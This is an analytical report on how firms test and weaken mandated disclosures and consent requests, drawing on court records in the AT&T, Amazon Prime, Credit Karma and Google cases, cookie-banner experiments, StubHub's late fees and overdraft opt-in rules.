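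### Weeks against years

Rules change much more slowly than firms can test their pages. Californian voters approved a law against obtaining privacy consent through dark patterns in November 2020, and the National Law Review reported at the time that the law would take effect on 1 January 2023. The state's privacy agency published its advice on dark patterns on 4 September 2024, according to the National Law Review's *California Regulator Cautions Businesses Against the Use of Dark Patterns* (2024). In the 200 weeks between the vote and the advice, a firm that takes three weeks over each test could have run more than 60 in a row on a single page. The state's earlier privacy rules also gave a firm that broke them 30 days to redesign its page, long enough to test a replacement.

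The difference in speed matters most for rules that ban particular designs, since a firm can find a new design before the regulator has described the old one. Rules that ban a result don't become outdated in the same way. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Avoiding Dark Patterns* explains that California defines a dark pattern as an interface with the "substantial effect" of impairing people's choices. That definition covers designs nobody has thought of yet, but someone still has to measure the effect of each new page.

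### What intent adds

California's definition of a dark pattern can cover designs produced by routine testing because it does not require proof that anyone meant to mislead. Prighter's *Requirements for Methods for Submitting CCPA Requests and Obtaining Consumer Consent* reproduces the regulation, under which a firm's intent is "not determinative" but remains a factor to consider. Consent that a firm obtains through a dark pattern does not count as consent, even if the firm did not mean to mislead. These provisions cover privacy choices, not health warnings or loan forms.

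A rule that depended on intent would miss most of what the example describes, because the firm's records would list variants and their conversion rates but include no memo about hiding the warning. In *Deception by Design*, Willis similarly argues that design driven by machine learning and experiments will produce deception unless the law checks it.

Blame is harder to settle. *Dark Patterns as Disloyal Design* (2025) locates the wrong in self-dealing, where a firm uses its control over a design to benefit itself at a vulnerable person's expense. On that view, a firm can be at fault without wanting to deceive anyone, because it chose to measure sales but not what customers understood. A team that has tested photographs for a year without thinking about the warning can be accused of carelessness. The case against it becomes much stronger once it has compared its page with the reference version,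 seen that the warning no longer works, and kept the page.

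## What do court records show about firms that studied their own disclosures?

Lawsuits sometimes force firms to hand over memos and test results that show what they knew about their own disclosures. The weight this evidence deserves depends on how far the case went. A finding is what a judge or jury concludes after weighing both sides, while an allegation is one side's claim, even when it quotes the other side's documents. Many cases end in a settlement, in which the firm typically pays and changes its conduct without admitting anything, so no court decides whether the allegations are true. The AT&T case produced findings about the company's own research. In the Amazon case, a judge ruled on some claims and the parties settled the rest. The cases against Credit Karma and Google ended in settlements.

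### AT&T's contract letter

From 1934, American telephone companies filed their prices and conditions with a federal regulator, and the filed terms were legally binding on customers. After Congress opened the market to competition in 1996, the regulator ended the filings and required companies to make contracts with their customers instead. AT&T had to send its terms to about 60 million residential long-distance customers. It used the new contract to stop customers from suing in court or joining class actions, and to limit the damages they could claim. AT&T and its competitors had recently faced several costly class actions.

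Customers accepted the contract by continuing to use or pay for the service. Anyone who objected had to call a toll-free number and cancel. A customer who ignored the mailing therefore lost these rights without noticing.

Writing for a federal appeals court in *Ting v. AT&T*, Tashima (2003) described how AT&T extensively researched customers' likely reactions before mailing them a contract. The cover letter told customers in bold type that their service and billing would not change and that "there's nothing you need to do". AT&T concluded from the research that most customers would stop reading at that point and throw the letter away, but it left the substance of the letter as it was. Its internal documents indicated that it specifically intended the letter to make customers less alert to the details of the contract. The letter mentioned a "new binding arbitration process" but never used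 the word "contract".

About 18 million customers received the contract with their monthly bill, in an envelope that did not mention it. The other 42 million received it in a separate envelope marked as containing important information. According to AT&T's research, 25% of customers were likely to open the separate mailing, about 10% would not even look at it, and 30% would read the whole contract. The 25% and the 30% cannot be shares of the same group, because customers had to open the envelope to read the contract. If the 30% refers only to people who opened it, fewer than 8% of customers would have read the whole contract. If it refers to all customers, AT&T still expected 70% of them not to read all of a contract that would bind them.

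In *Ting v. AT&T*, Zimmerman (2002) made findings of fact as the trial judge and barred AT&T from enforcing the contested terms. The appeals court upheld part of that ruling. According to Public Justice's *Ting v. AT&T*, an account by the customers' lawyers, the terms struck down included the ban on class actions and a secrecy rule for disputes, and the Supreme Court let the decision stand in October 2003. The injunction applied only to the contract's terms and did not cover the letter's design.

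Willis treats the mailing as an example of a firm using market testing to design a disclosure that people will not read. The appeals court's account supports only the narrower conclusion that AT&T wrote a letter meant to lower customers' guard, learned from its research that the letter would work, and sent it. Tashima does not describe AT&T testing several letters and choosing the one that the fewest people read.

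### Amazon's clearer sign-up pages

Amazon tried clearer versions of a disclosure about Prime more than once, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Prime is a subscription that includes fast delivery and cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year in 2023. Amazon offers it to shoppers while they are paying for something else, and it renews automatically until they cancel. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), a 2010 law, requires firms selling such subscriptions online to disclose all the important terms clearly and conspicuously before taking the customer's billing details. They must also get the customer's express informed consent and provide a simple way to cancel.

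The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023) sets out allegations against Amazon and quotes the company's internal documents at length. In 2018, shoppers reached a page where, to continue, they had to click either a large orange button that enrolled them in Prime or a less conspicuous blue link that declined it. The price and automatic renewal appeared in small print at the bottom. An internal team working on an initiative called Project Lucent concluded that shoppers overlooked the link, did not realize that the button enrolled them, and missed the price. The team tested clearer versions on a small group of American customers.

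| Part of the page | Existing version | Clearer version tested in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up button | "Get FREE two-day shipping" | "Start your 30-day FREE trial" |
| Link to decline | "Continue without fast, free shipping" | "No Thanks" |
| Price and renewal | In the fine print | Also stated outside the fine print |

The FTC alleged that the changes reduced subscriptions and that the Prime division then ended the project. Amazon judged that division largely by its subscriber numbers, and judged the team pressing for clearer pages partly by how many customer "frustrations" it removed. When the two groups met in September 2018, the main question was how many sign-ups Amazon would give up to prevent unintended ones.

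The dispute went to a senior executive, Russell Grandinetti, in 2019. At the meeting, executive Neil Lindsay suggested making Prime as easy to decline as to join, an idea he called "scary". Grandinetti told the division to improve the page, but only "while not hurting signups".

Staff tried again in 2020, writing in a memo that Amazon had built up a "clarity debt". They called its approach short-sighted because its experiments focused on sign-ups and paid members and used the existing page as the baseline. By that measure, any change that prevents accidental sign-ups looks like a loss. In September Amazon gave American shoppers a "No thanks" button, put the price outside the terms and conditions, and relabelled the sign-up button to mention Prime or a free trial. Subscriptions fell, and by November the division was on course to miss its financial goals. Executives reversed the changes in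 December. The next month one of them, Jamil Ghani, wrote to Lindsay that the abandoned page had been close to the "minimum bar" for the improvements they had wanted.

Managers then prepared another memo, which Lindsay and Ghani approved as a draft. They cited the company's experiments to argue against abruptly making sign-up clearer because of the "shock to business performance". The FTC opened its investigation in March 2021. In May, Amazon decided to make changes, a decision the FTC attributed to pressure from itself and European regulators.

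If these allegations are right, Amazon had something close to a reference version of its own page and dropped it because it sold fewer subscriptions. The fall in sign-ups does not measure how many people the old page had misled, because some shoppers may have understood both "free two-day shipping" and "free trial" and found the first more attractive. The published complaint also blacks out the size of the losses, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the disclosure's effect Amazon removed by going back to the old page.

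The FTC alleged that Amazon's staff tested clearer pages and that its executives returned to the less clear one. That is not a search for ever weaker disclosures. The FTC did allege that the Prime division regularly tested new designs for its sign-up pages, but the paragraphs immediately after that statement are also blacked out.

### What the judge decided about Prime

On 17 September 2025, Judge John Chun of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington granted the FTC partial summary judgment in *Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com, Inc*. Summary judgment lets a judge decide an issue without a trial if no reasonable jury could reach a different answer. Chun held that ROSCA covers Prime and that Amazon had broken it by collecting customers' billing information before disclosing all the important terms. Amazon argued that it had disclosed the terms before getting consent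 to use the billing information, but the law requires disclosure before a firm obtains the information. Screenshots of the pages in order were enough to settle the point, so the judge needed no evidence about what shoppers understood.

He left the questions closest to neutralization for a jury:

| Question | Evidence for the FTC | Evidence for Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Were the terms clear and conspicuous? | One page described Prime as "FREE" four times and promised "no commitments" | An expert said the design made shoppers more likely to notice the terms |
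| Did shoppers give informed consent? | Survey evidence suggested that some had not | Shoppers were likely to understand that the bright button bought Prime |
| Was it simple to cancel? | Members had to confirm their wish to leave on three pages | Data suggested that people could find and complete the process |

The documents about accidental sign-ups were also open to dispute. One internal document called these sign-ups "an unspoken cancer" that the company needed to correct. But several employees testified that only a small number of people had joined by mistake, and Amazon had set up a team to remove shoppers' frustrations. No court therefore found that Amazon's disclosures were unclear, or that Amazon kept them because they were unclear.

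The judge came closest to ruling on what Amazon learned from its tests when he considered the executives' liability. He held that Lindsay and Ghani would be personally liable for whatever violations the FTC established. They controlled the sign-up and cancellation pages and repeatedly received reports of customers' problems. Lindsay also knew that changes to the sign-up button reduced the number of people enrolled without their consent, so at least part of the drop in sign-ups came from people who had not meant to join. The FTC did not have to prove that either man intended to deceive anyone. The judge left Grandinetti's liability for trial because the Prime division did not report directly to him until 2021.

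The record shows that Amazon members who wanted to cancel had to click a button labelled "Cancel My Benefits", which only opened another page. After the European Commission raised concerns, Amazon changed the label in Europe to "Continue to Cancel" in 2021, so that members would not think they had finished. It did not make the same change in the United States until October 2022.

### What Amazon agreed to change

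Amazon settled eight days after the ruling, before a jury could consider the remaining questions. The company agreed to $1.5 billion in refunds and a $1 billion civil penalty, without admitting or denying the allegations except as specifically stated in the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2025). The FTC said the penalty was the largest ever for breaking one of its rules, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). Together, the refunds and penalty equal about a tenth of the $25 billion that the FTC says Prime fees bring in each year.

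Amazon had to automatically refund up to $51 to people who joined Prime through the disputed pages between June 2019 and June 2025 and used no more than three Prime benefits in any year after joining. This let many people get refunds without proving that they had been misled. Light use is only a rough sign that somebody joined by accident, but relying on it spares people from having to remember a click they made years earlier.

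The design terms resemble the pages Amazon had tested. The sign-up button must mention Prime membership, and customers must have a clear way to decline without saying they don't want free shipping. Every sign-up page must show the price and say that the subscription renews. Amazon must also remove a grey box under the sign-up button that advertised the free trial and made the button look larger. These terms rule out several features of the 2018 page. The requirement to mention Prime also goes further than the 2018 test version did, since its button offered only a "free trial".

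Amazon can still test pages that meet these terms. The order requires disclosures that reasonable consumers can easily notice and understand, but it does not fix the size or position of the price. For five years Amazon must keep complaints, refund requests and a copy of each sign-up and cancellation page. The list of records does not specifically mention A/B tests, so the FTC might be able to see every page without seeing which ones Amazon compared or why it chose one over another.

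### Credit Karma's "pre-approved" offers

Credit Karma lets people monitor their credit scores and advertises other firms' credit cards and loans to them. The FTC alleged in *In the Matter of Credit Karma, LLC* (2022) that from February 2018 to April 2021 the company told members they were "pre-approved" for products although no lender had approved them. For many of these offers, lenders turned down almost a third of applicants. Applying also triggered a credit check, which in many cases lowered the score of someone who was then refused.

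Credit Karma ran A/B tests comparing "pre-approved" with a statement that the member had "Excellent" odds of approval. More people clicked on "pre-approved". The size of the increase is blacked out, but an internal document attributed it to the "certainty" the claim gave people. That explanation matters because a higher click rate alone does not show that a claim misleads anyone. The FTC also cited training materials that told customer service staff to expect calls from members who could not understand why a lender had declined them for a pre-approved card.

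Some of the emails contained a correction. In one, Credit Karma put the words "not a guarantee of approval" in a footnote more than 20 lines below the first "Apply now" link. In another, it conceded below the button that approval was not guaranteed but added that 90% of pre-approved applicants got the card. The FTC alleged that this figure was false too. Readers who trusted the subject line had little reason to look for either statement.

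The case is only indirect evidence about mandated disclosures. The FTC accused Credit Karma of making deceptive claims, not of breaking a rule that required the footnote. It also did not allege that the company had tested different positions for the footnote. But by choosing the headline that made people most confident, Credit Karma may have made the footnote less effective without testing it.

Credit Karma settled with the FTC without admitting or denying the allegations, and the order in *In the Matter of Credit Karma, LLC* became final in January 2023. The company paid $3 million and accepted a ban on misleading claims about approval. It must also keep records of relevant A/B tests, surveys and eye-tracking studies for five years, a duty that Amazon's much larger settlement does not explicitly impose.

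### Google's location switch

Arizona made an allegation against Google similar to the one about Amazon's sign-up page. It sued in 2020, accusing the company of misleading people about how it collected their location. According to the state, a version of Android put the switch for turning off location in an easy-to-reach spot, and many more people used it. Google allegedly treated this as a problem, removed the switch from that spot on its own phones and pressed other phone makers to do the same. Google disputed this account and settled for $85 million in 2022, so no court decided whether the allegation was true.

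The switch was a control, not a legally required disclosure. The allegation is still relevant to requests for consent, because a person who has read a notice about location tracking can act on it only by finding the setting. Moving the switch can therefore make an accurate notice ineffective without changing its wording. Arizona's account suggests that Google learned how much the switch's position mattered by releasing the easier version and watching what people did.

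### Which cases come to light

Regulators tend to sue firms that draw many complaints or whose documents look damaging. A firm that tested a clearer page, lost some sales and kept the page anyway would give regulators little reason to sue. Court records therefore cannot show what share of firms behave as the FTC says Amazon did. They may also leave out many firms that behave worse but write less down.

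The Amazon investigation shows how easily evidence can stay hidden. The FTC initially agreed to search the files of eight employees Amazon had proposed, out of roughly 500 who might have held relevant material. A year later it had received fewer than 9,000 documents. In March 2022 Business Insider published leaked information about the sign-up and cancellation pages, and the FTC realized that Amazon had not handed over much of it. The agency alleged that Amazon had deliberately proposed search terms and employees that would miss the most damaging material. Judge Chun did not decide whether that was true, but he found enough evidence that Amazon had withheld information to leave the issue for trial.

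The FTC also alleged that executives had marked ordinary business documents as legally privileged, which can keep them out of a lawsuit. When a manager raised a concern in an email to a large group, a vice president replied that it was "not appropriate to have this conversation over email". Firms can learn from such cases to discuss their tests more carefully, so future court records may contain fewer frank memos even if the testing itself doesn't change.

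The four cases are good evidence that some firms knowingly keep disclosures weak, but weaker evidence that they search systematically for the weakest one. None proves that a firm tested version after version of a mandated disclosure until it stopped working. The best-established facts are about AT&T, which researched a single letter and then sent it. Amazon and Google allegedly learned that a clearer design changed what people did, then withdrew it. Credit Karma allegedly chose the claim that made people feel most certain.

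An investigator would need the firm's complete test log, including the rejected variants and the reasons it gave for rejecting them, to tell a deliberate search from routine A/B testing. The public versions of the Amazon and Credit Karma complaints omit even the size of the differences between variants.

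## What happened to cookie consent banners?

Firms that test cookie banners often publish the results, whereas the FTC had to sue Amazon to learn how its clearer pages performed. Vendors of ready-made banners sell the tests to websites and advertise the gains. Researchers have run the same kind of experiment, so it is possible to check what the designs do.

EU law leaves most of the design of cookie banners to websites. The ePrivacy Directive allows a site to store tracking cookies only if the visitor has agreed. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, requires that agreement to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". In *Survey of academic studies measuring the effect of dark patterns*, written at the French data protection authority CNIL, Bielova (2022) explains that these general requirements left website owners plenty of room to test banners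 on their users. Regulators have since issued more detailed guidelines on accept and reject buttons, but Bielova still calls the design space "enormous".

Websites used that leeway immediately. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) examined 1,000 banners from popular European sites, collected three months after the GDPR took effect. Only 3.2% had buttons for both accepting and declining. Another 68% had only a button to confirm, and 28% gave visitors no choice. More than half steered people towards agreeing, for instance by highlighting the accept button or ticking boxes in advance.

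### A market in banner tests

The logistics company DHL tested the position, colours, wording, animations and icons of its banners, and OneTrust (2021), which sold it the software, reported that the opt-in rate rose by 40%. OneTrust advises customers to test several designs, retest the best ones against each other and install the winner. *Progress Software Increases Opt-In Rates with OneTrust A/B Testing*, published by OneTrust's CookiePro brand, describes a similar test of three designs on European visitors. A pop-up had an opt-in rate of 83%, compared with 76% for a banner at the bottom of the page.

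*Cookie Consent A/B Testing*, by the smaller vendor FlexyConsent, promises gains of 15% to 40%. It warns that accept and reject buttons must be equally prominent, then suggests testing shades of colour "within compliance". Its list of things to measure includes the consent rate, visitors' time on the site and advertising revenue, but not whether anyone understood the request.

These are advertisements, so they are good evidence that firms test banners but poor evidence of how much the tests achieve. The vendors' findings also conflict. FlexyConsent reports that bottom banners beat overlays and short text beats long, but Progress Software's pop-up beat its bottom banner, and DHL's winning design displayed the full text.

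Public bodies run such tests too. Teaching Vacancies, a British government website for teaching jobs, must ask permission to use analytics cookies, which show staff how people move through the site. Staff wanted more people to agree so that they would get better data. *A/B test* describes two rounds of tests on 254,756 users. The table shows the second-round results for three versions of the government's standard banner, which has an accept button and a reject button. It leaves out users who looked at only one page.

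| Position of the banner | Opted in | Clicked "reject" | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the page, disappears on scrolling | 33% | 2.6% | 64% |
| Top of the screen, stays in view | 53% | 5.3% | 42% |
| Bottom of the screen, stays in view | 68% | 6.5% | 26% |

Moving the banner doubled the number of opt-ins by getting answers from people who would otherwise have ignored it. It didn't make users more willing to accept cookies, as 91% to 93% of those who answered agreed in all three positions. Changing the background colour had almost no effect.

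The staff also tried a banner that blocked the site until the user chose, and 98% opted in. They rejected it, partly because they suspected it discouraged people from thinking about the choice, and put the standard banner at the bottom of the screen instead. So even a service that sells nothing chose its banner largely based on how many people would opt in.

### Six banners on thousands of websites

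*Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) is the most realistic test of banner designs. The researchers recruited American adults through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and got usable data from 563 of them. Participants installed a Chrome extension that showed the researchers' banner on websites, replacing the site's banner if it had one. Where possible, the extension passed the person's answer on to the site, so refusing had real consequences.

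Participants first visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed as usual for a week. For each new website, the extension chose one of six banner designs at random. The neutral reference design listed "cookie settings", "accept all" and "reject all" as equal options. People could also close any banner with an X.

With the neutral banner, 65% accepted all cookies on the assigned sites and 61% did so in their own browsing. The next table shows how the other designs changed behaviour during the week of ordinary browsing, in percentage points.

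| Design | Accepted all | Rejected all | Closed the banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral version | 61% | 14% | 22% |
| "Reject all" hidden behind settings | +5.4 | −9.4 | +1.9 |
| "Accept all" hidden behind settings | −42.7 | +8.6 | +30.2 |
| "Accept all" listed first | +3.8 | −0.1 | −4.1 |
| "Reject all" listed first | +0.4 | +2.0 | −2.3 |
| "Accept all" first, other options grey | +3.1 | −1.6 | −2.0 |

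Obstruction, or making an option harder to reach, had by far the largest effect. Hiding "reject all" behind one extra click removed about two-thirds of refusals during the week. On the assigned sites, it cut refusals by 17.8 points, from 24% of visits to about 6%. Only about half of the lost refusals became acceptances. In the other cases, people closed the banner or picked individual types of cookie.

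The order and colour of the options had much less effect. Listing "accept all" first raised acceptance by 3.8 points, mostly among people who would otherwise have closed the banner. Greying out the other options as well had no measurable further effect.

In a survey at the end of the study, 52.2% of participants said that clicking the X on a banner rejects cookies. Only 21.7% said it accepts them, which is how American websites normally treat it. More than a fifth of the neutral banners ended with a click on the X, so many people who meant to refuse probably agreed to tracking, even though the button was easy to see and the question was clear.

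The participants had volunteered to let researchers watch their browsing, so they may mind tracking less than other Americans. They also see fewer banners than Europeans. Bielova compared ten earlier studies and warned European regulators about this difference, because Europeans have had years to grow tired of consent requests.

### When almost everybody agrees

Habit can be strong enough to hide the effect of design. For *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2021), Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues asked 228 people in the United Kingdom for their first impressions of eight invented news websites. Each site opened with a consent request, which was the real subject of the study. They varied whether "Agree" was already selected, whether its button was blue, and whether people had to click "Manage options" to reach "Do Not Agree".

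Participants consented 93.8% of the time, and the three dark patterns made no clear difference, because agreement that high left little room for an increase. Only 4% of participants gave different answers on different sites.

In a second experiment with 255 new participants, Graßl and colleagues reversed the tricks to favour refusal. Agreement fell to 53.2%. Selecting "Do Not Agree" in advance doubled the odds of refusing, and hiding "Agree" multiplied them by 2.5. Making the refusal button blue had no effect, and Farronato and colleagues later found much the same for colour.

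People clicked on the option in front of them, and in both experiments they said they had not read the request at all about 40% of the time and had read it fully only 10% to 12% of the time. The second experiment therefore does not show that half of the participants had thought about privacy and decided against tracking. Oddly, obstruction made people feel slightly more in control of their data, whichever option it hid, so asking users whether they feel in control would be a poor way to detect obstruction.

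The study showed participants invented websites for three seconds each, and nobody's data was at stake. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) suggests that people in such experiments share more freely because they expect researchers to protect them.

Utz and colleagues avoided that problem by testing banners on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website who did not know they were in an experiment. A thin bar at the top of the page got a response from 2.9% of visitors, a bar at the bottom from 9.6%, and a box in the bottom left corner from 37.1%. The bars were the most common designs on real websites in 2018, when many sites treated silence as agreement.

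Pre-ticked boxes had an even larger effect. When the boxes for each type of cookie or each outside company were ticked in advance, about 30% of phone users and 10% of desktop users accepted everything. When visitors had to tick the boxes themselves, fewer than one in a thousand did. Utz and colleagues checked this against three million records from Cookiebot, a consent-software company. Among people who made a choice, 98.8% accepted when the boxes were already ticked and 5.6% when they were not. The websites in the Cookiebot records chose their own designs, so differences between the sites may explain part of the gap, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

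### Why the numbers disagree

A vendor can advertise a 40% gain in consent while researchers report a gain of four percentage points, and both can be right, because the vendor's figure is relative to the starting rate. If consent rises from 20% to 28% of visitors, for example, the gain is eight points, or 40%. Similarly, the 17.8-point drop in refusals reported by Farronato and colleagues is a 74% drop in relative terms.

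Opt-in rates also depend on which users are counted. The best position tested on Teaching Vacancies had an opt-in rate of 68% among users who looked at more than one page, but 33% among all users. The gap was wider in the German experiment. On a banner with pre-ticked cookie types, 84% of the visitors who either accepted or declined everything accepted, but under a third of everyone who saw the banner did.

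Vendors and researchers also test different things. All six designs that Farronato and colleagues tested were pop-ups, so their results don't include gains from moving a banner to a better part of the screen. Teaching Vacancies got most of its extra opt-ins from that kind of change. Moving a banner mostly adds opt-ins from people who would otherwise not have answered. In Europe, a site needs a clear yes before it may track someone, so each of these opt-ins gives it one more person it can track.

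The vendors' figures are probably too high as well, because vendors choose which customers to write about and have little reason to pick one whose test found nothing. The winner's curse inflates the figures too.

### One answer for every website

A well-designed banner still takes time to answer. Farronato and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 7.3 seconds on each neutral banner and visited 53 different websites a week. If every site showed a banner, each person's time spent answering them would be worth about $4 a week at the average American wage of $36 an hour. They therefore compared better banners with a one-time choice in the browser that every website must obey.

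The comparison uses a statistical model to estimate how much people value accepting cookies, refusing them and avoiding extra clicks, and converts those values into dollars based on what people's time is worth. Only the differences between the dollar amounts are meaningful.

| Policy | Average benefit per person per week | Benefit to people who strongly dislike tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Usual American banner: refusal hidden, closing means yes | $2.03 | −$2.63 |
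| European norm: neutral banner, closing means no | $2.58 | $0.91 |
| Best banner: neutral, closing means yes, everyone knows it | $2.89 | $0.60 |
| One choice in the browser | $6.63 | $5.03 |

A browser-wide choice is worth $3.74 a week more than the best banner, and nearly all of the gain comes from saved time. The best banner would match it only if people dealt with each banner in 0.64 seconds. In the survey, 62.4% of participants preferred a browser-wide tool and 13.4% preferred to choose site by site.

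The model's weakness is its assumption that the browser's settings page is neutral and that everybody makes a choice there. A browser maker that earns money from advertising, as Google does with Chrome, has the same reason as any website to hide the option to refuse. Farronato and colleagues point out that their "accept everywhere" policy can represent this case, in which the setting is hidden and websites track by default. Under that policy, the average benefit is still $5.81, because most people accept anyway and save time. But people who strongly dislike tracking get only $0.37, less than the European banner gives them. Apple earns much less from tracking, and only about 44% of iPhone users agree to its prompt about tracking by apps, which shows how much the choice of designer matters.

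### What regulators did

European regulators have mostly targeted particular designs. The EU's highest court held in October 2019 that a pre-ticked box is not consent, which ruled out the most effective design in the German experiment. At the end of 2021 the CNIL fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because visitors could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. In September 2025 it fined Google €325 million in a case partly about cookies, and the clothing retailer Shein €150 million for cookie violations.

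Regulators rarely rely on experiments. The CNIL's Facebook decision mentioned a user study, but Bielova found few other decisions by European authorities that mentioned one. Counting clicks costs less than running an experiment and is easier to defend in court.

Under the resulting rule, refusing must be as simple and as visible as accepting, as the French consent-software vendor Gimii tells website owners in *Cookie banners*. The evidence supports this rule, which targets obstruction. Of the tactics Farronato and colleagues tested that a website would want to use, obstruction had the strongest effect, and in their model, removing it accounts for much of the gain from the American banner to the European one. The rule does not cover position, timing or wording, so firms keep testing those. It also does not settle what closing a banner means. According to Farronato and colleagues, regulators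 in France and Luxembourg treat it as a refusal, while those in Italy and Sweden treat it as indecision.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to go further. Draft Article 88b of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law, would have made websites obey a yes or no sent automatically by the visitor's browser instead of asking repeatedly, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

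The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, removed the article from its text in June 2026 after heavy lobbying in which Google played a central role, according to the trade news site PPC Land. The campaign group noyb accused the Council of keeping banners to benefit the tracking industry. In noyb's *Open Letter*, a coalition of 19 organizations, businesses and academics then called on the EU to "kill the cookie banner".

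On 21 October 2026, EU member states agreed on their final position for the Digital Omnibus talks. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the position lists six purposes for which a site would need no consent, such as counting its audience. It would also make a site wait four months after a refusal before asking again. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) described the result as fewer cookie banners, but not too few.

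Waiting four months to ask again is better than showing a banner on every visit, but it still favours the website. Suppose people who want to refuse click "accept" by mistake one time in ten. A site that asks at the first visit and again after four and eight months would get a yes from 27% of them within the year. With a browser signal, they would have to answer correctly only once.

None of this is law yet. Stroebele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the European Parliament had more than 1,500 amendments to work through and aimed to settle its position in February 2027. Negotiations with the Council can start only after that, and Parliament could still try to restore the browser signal.

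The United States has moved faster on browser privacy signals. Twelve state privacy laws require firms to respect one called Global Privacy Control, according to Farronato and colleagues. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counts at least 385,000 websites that have implemented it. An earlier signal, Do Not Track, failed because websites could ignore it.

### What carries over to warnings

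The findings on banner position apply best to AI warnings. Moving a box across the screen changed the share of people who responded from 2.9% to 37.1%, so a safety warning in a thin bar at the top of a page is likely to be ignored too. But people who respond haven't necessarily read the message. Of the 61 people who told Utz and colleagues why they had clicked on a banner, 44 said they did so because it annoyed them.

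Obstruction is harder to apply to warnings, which have no "reject" button to hide. A firm would have to obstruct whatever the reader wants to do next, such as canceling an order or looking at a safer product.

People may also become less habituated to warnings than to cookie banners, since they can see dozens of banners a week but may see a particular warning only once a year.

More than 60% of Farronato and colleagues' participants accepted cookies even on a neutral banner, so a firm's acceptance rate means little unless it is compared with the rate for a neutral version. This comparison is easy for banners because websites record every click. Readers of a warning usually leave no such record, so testing whether it worked requires comparing sales with and without it or asking customers what it said.

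## What happened to fee and credit disclosures?

The effects of fee disclosures are easier to measure than those of most warnings, because the amount customers pay shows whether a disclosure changed their choices. American banks and the ticket site StubHub weakened the effect of fee information by changing when and how customers saw it. Fund managers in India and Mexico restructured their fees so that the figure customers looked at covered less of the cost.

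### Showing the fee at the end

StubHub is an American website for reselling concert and sports tickets. The seller sets a list price, and in 2015 StubHub added a buyer's fee of about 15%. Since January 2014 the site had shown prices with all fees included. For about ten days in August 2015, it randomly assigned half of its American visitors to a version that showed only the list price until the checkout page. The other half still saw full prices from the start and were told that nothing would be added. Several million people took part.

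*Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) found that visitors to a ticket site who saw the fee late spent 21% more than those who saw it upfront and were 14% more likely to buy at least once. They also chose more expensive tickets. Moving from a $100 seat to a $200 seat costs $115 more with the fee, but appears to cost only $100 more when the fee is hidden. Among visitors who bought, those who saw the fee late spent 5.4% more on average, which accounts for at least 28% of the extra revenue.

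The fee put people off when it appeared. Among visitors who reached the last page before payment, 18.5% of the late-fee group bought, compared with 33.4% of the other group. But the lower prices shown earlier had drawn in so many more people that sales still rose. Fewer than a quarter of the late-fee group went back to look for a cheaper ticket. Everyone saw the full price before paying, so StubHub would have met any rule that required only disclosure before purchase.

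Experience reduced the effect a little. Among people who had visited the site at least ten times, the late fee raised spending by 15%. After the experiment, StubHub moved the whole site to late fees, and for the next three months buyers who had already seen them for ten days spent as much as buyers seeing them for the first time. Sellers responded by listing more front-row seats, and the share of list prices ending in .00 or .99 rose by about five percentage points, since buyers now saw the list price first.

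An earlier StubHub experiment suggests the same thing. In 2012, when the site normally showed fees late in the purchase, it displayed full prices upfront for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer matches, and shoppers were about 12% less likely to buy tickets to those matches. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in thirteen.

By contrast, a German cinema chain had the same online sales whether it showed its surcharge for 3D films early or only at checkout. Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues studied more than 34,000 of its customers and found that those who saw the surcharge late were more likely to start buying but also more likely to drop out. A cinema customer has usually picked the film already and can easily go back a page. A StubHub shopper who goes back has to compare dozens of seats again and work out the fee on each, which may be why so few did.

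The 21% figure also depends on what other sites did. Ticketmaster and others added their fees at checkout too, so some visitors who left StubHub after seeing its full prices may have bought from a rival that only looked cheaper. The experiment measures how much one site gained by showing fees late when its rivals did the same, not how much ticket sales would fall if every site had to show full prices. For 20 months, StubHub was in the position of Transparent, the honest hotel in Gabaix and Laibson's example, before it gave up showing full prices upfront.

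### Signing customers up for overdraft fees

An American bank could once let a customer with an empty account buy a cup of coffee by card and then charge about $27 for covering it. The median card overdraft was $20. If the customer repaid that in a week, the fee was equivalent to an annual interest rate of more than 7,000%. The 14% of customers who overdrew at least five times a year paid over 90% of all overdraft fees.

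Since 2010, federal rules have barred banks from charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and one-off debit card purchases unless the customer has agreed to them. The regulators expected most people to do nothing and so avoid the fees. They had in mind pension saving, where one study found that automatic enrollment had nearly doubled participation among new employees, to over 85%.

They also protected the default with strict disclosure rules. A bank must give customers a separate notice containing only its fees and any cheaper alternatives. Customers must actively opt in, and those who do must get written confirmation. Banks may not offer worse accounts to those who decline.

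Willis (2013), in *When Nudges Fail*, gathered the results, which vary a lot between sources.

| Group of customers | Share who signed up |
|---|---|
| One large bank, late 2010: ten or more past overdrafts a year | 53% |
| Same bank: four to nine | 41% |
| Same bank: fewer than four | 21% |
| Several large banks, end of 2010: all accounts | 15% |
| Some of those large banks, 2012: new accounts | over 50% |
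| Community banks offering the service: all accounts | 60% |

The rule took many people out of the fee system, including almost half of the heaviest users at the first bank. But the customers it was mainly meant for were the most likely to sign up again. An industry estimate put total overdraft revenue in 2011 at $31.6 billion, a fall of less than 15%. That total includes fees on cheques and regular payments, which the rule did not cover. If the whole fall came from the transactions it covered, which had brought in about $20 billion in 2009, revenue from those fell by at most 28%. Meanwhile, fees per overdraft rose to between $30 and $35.

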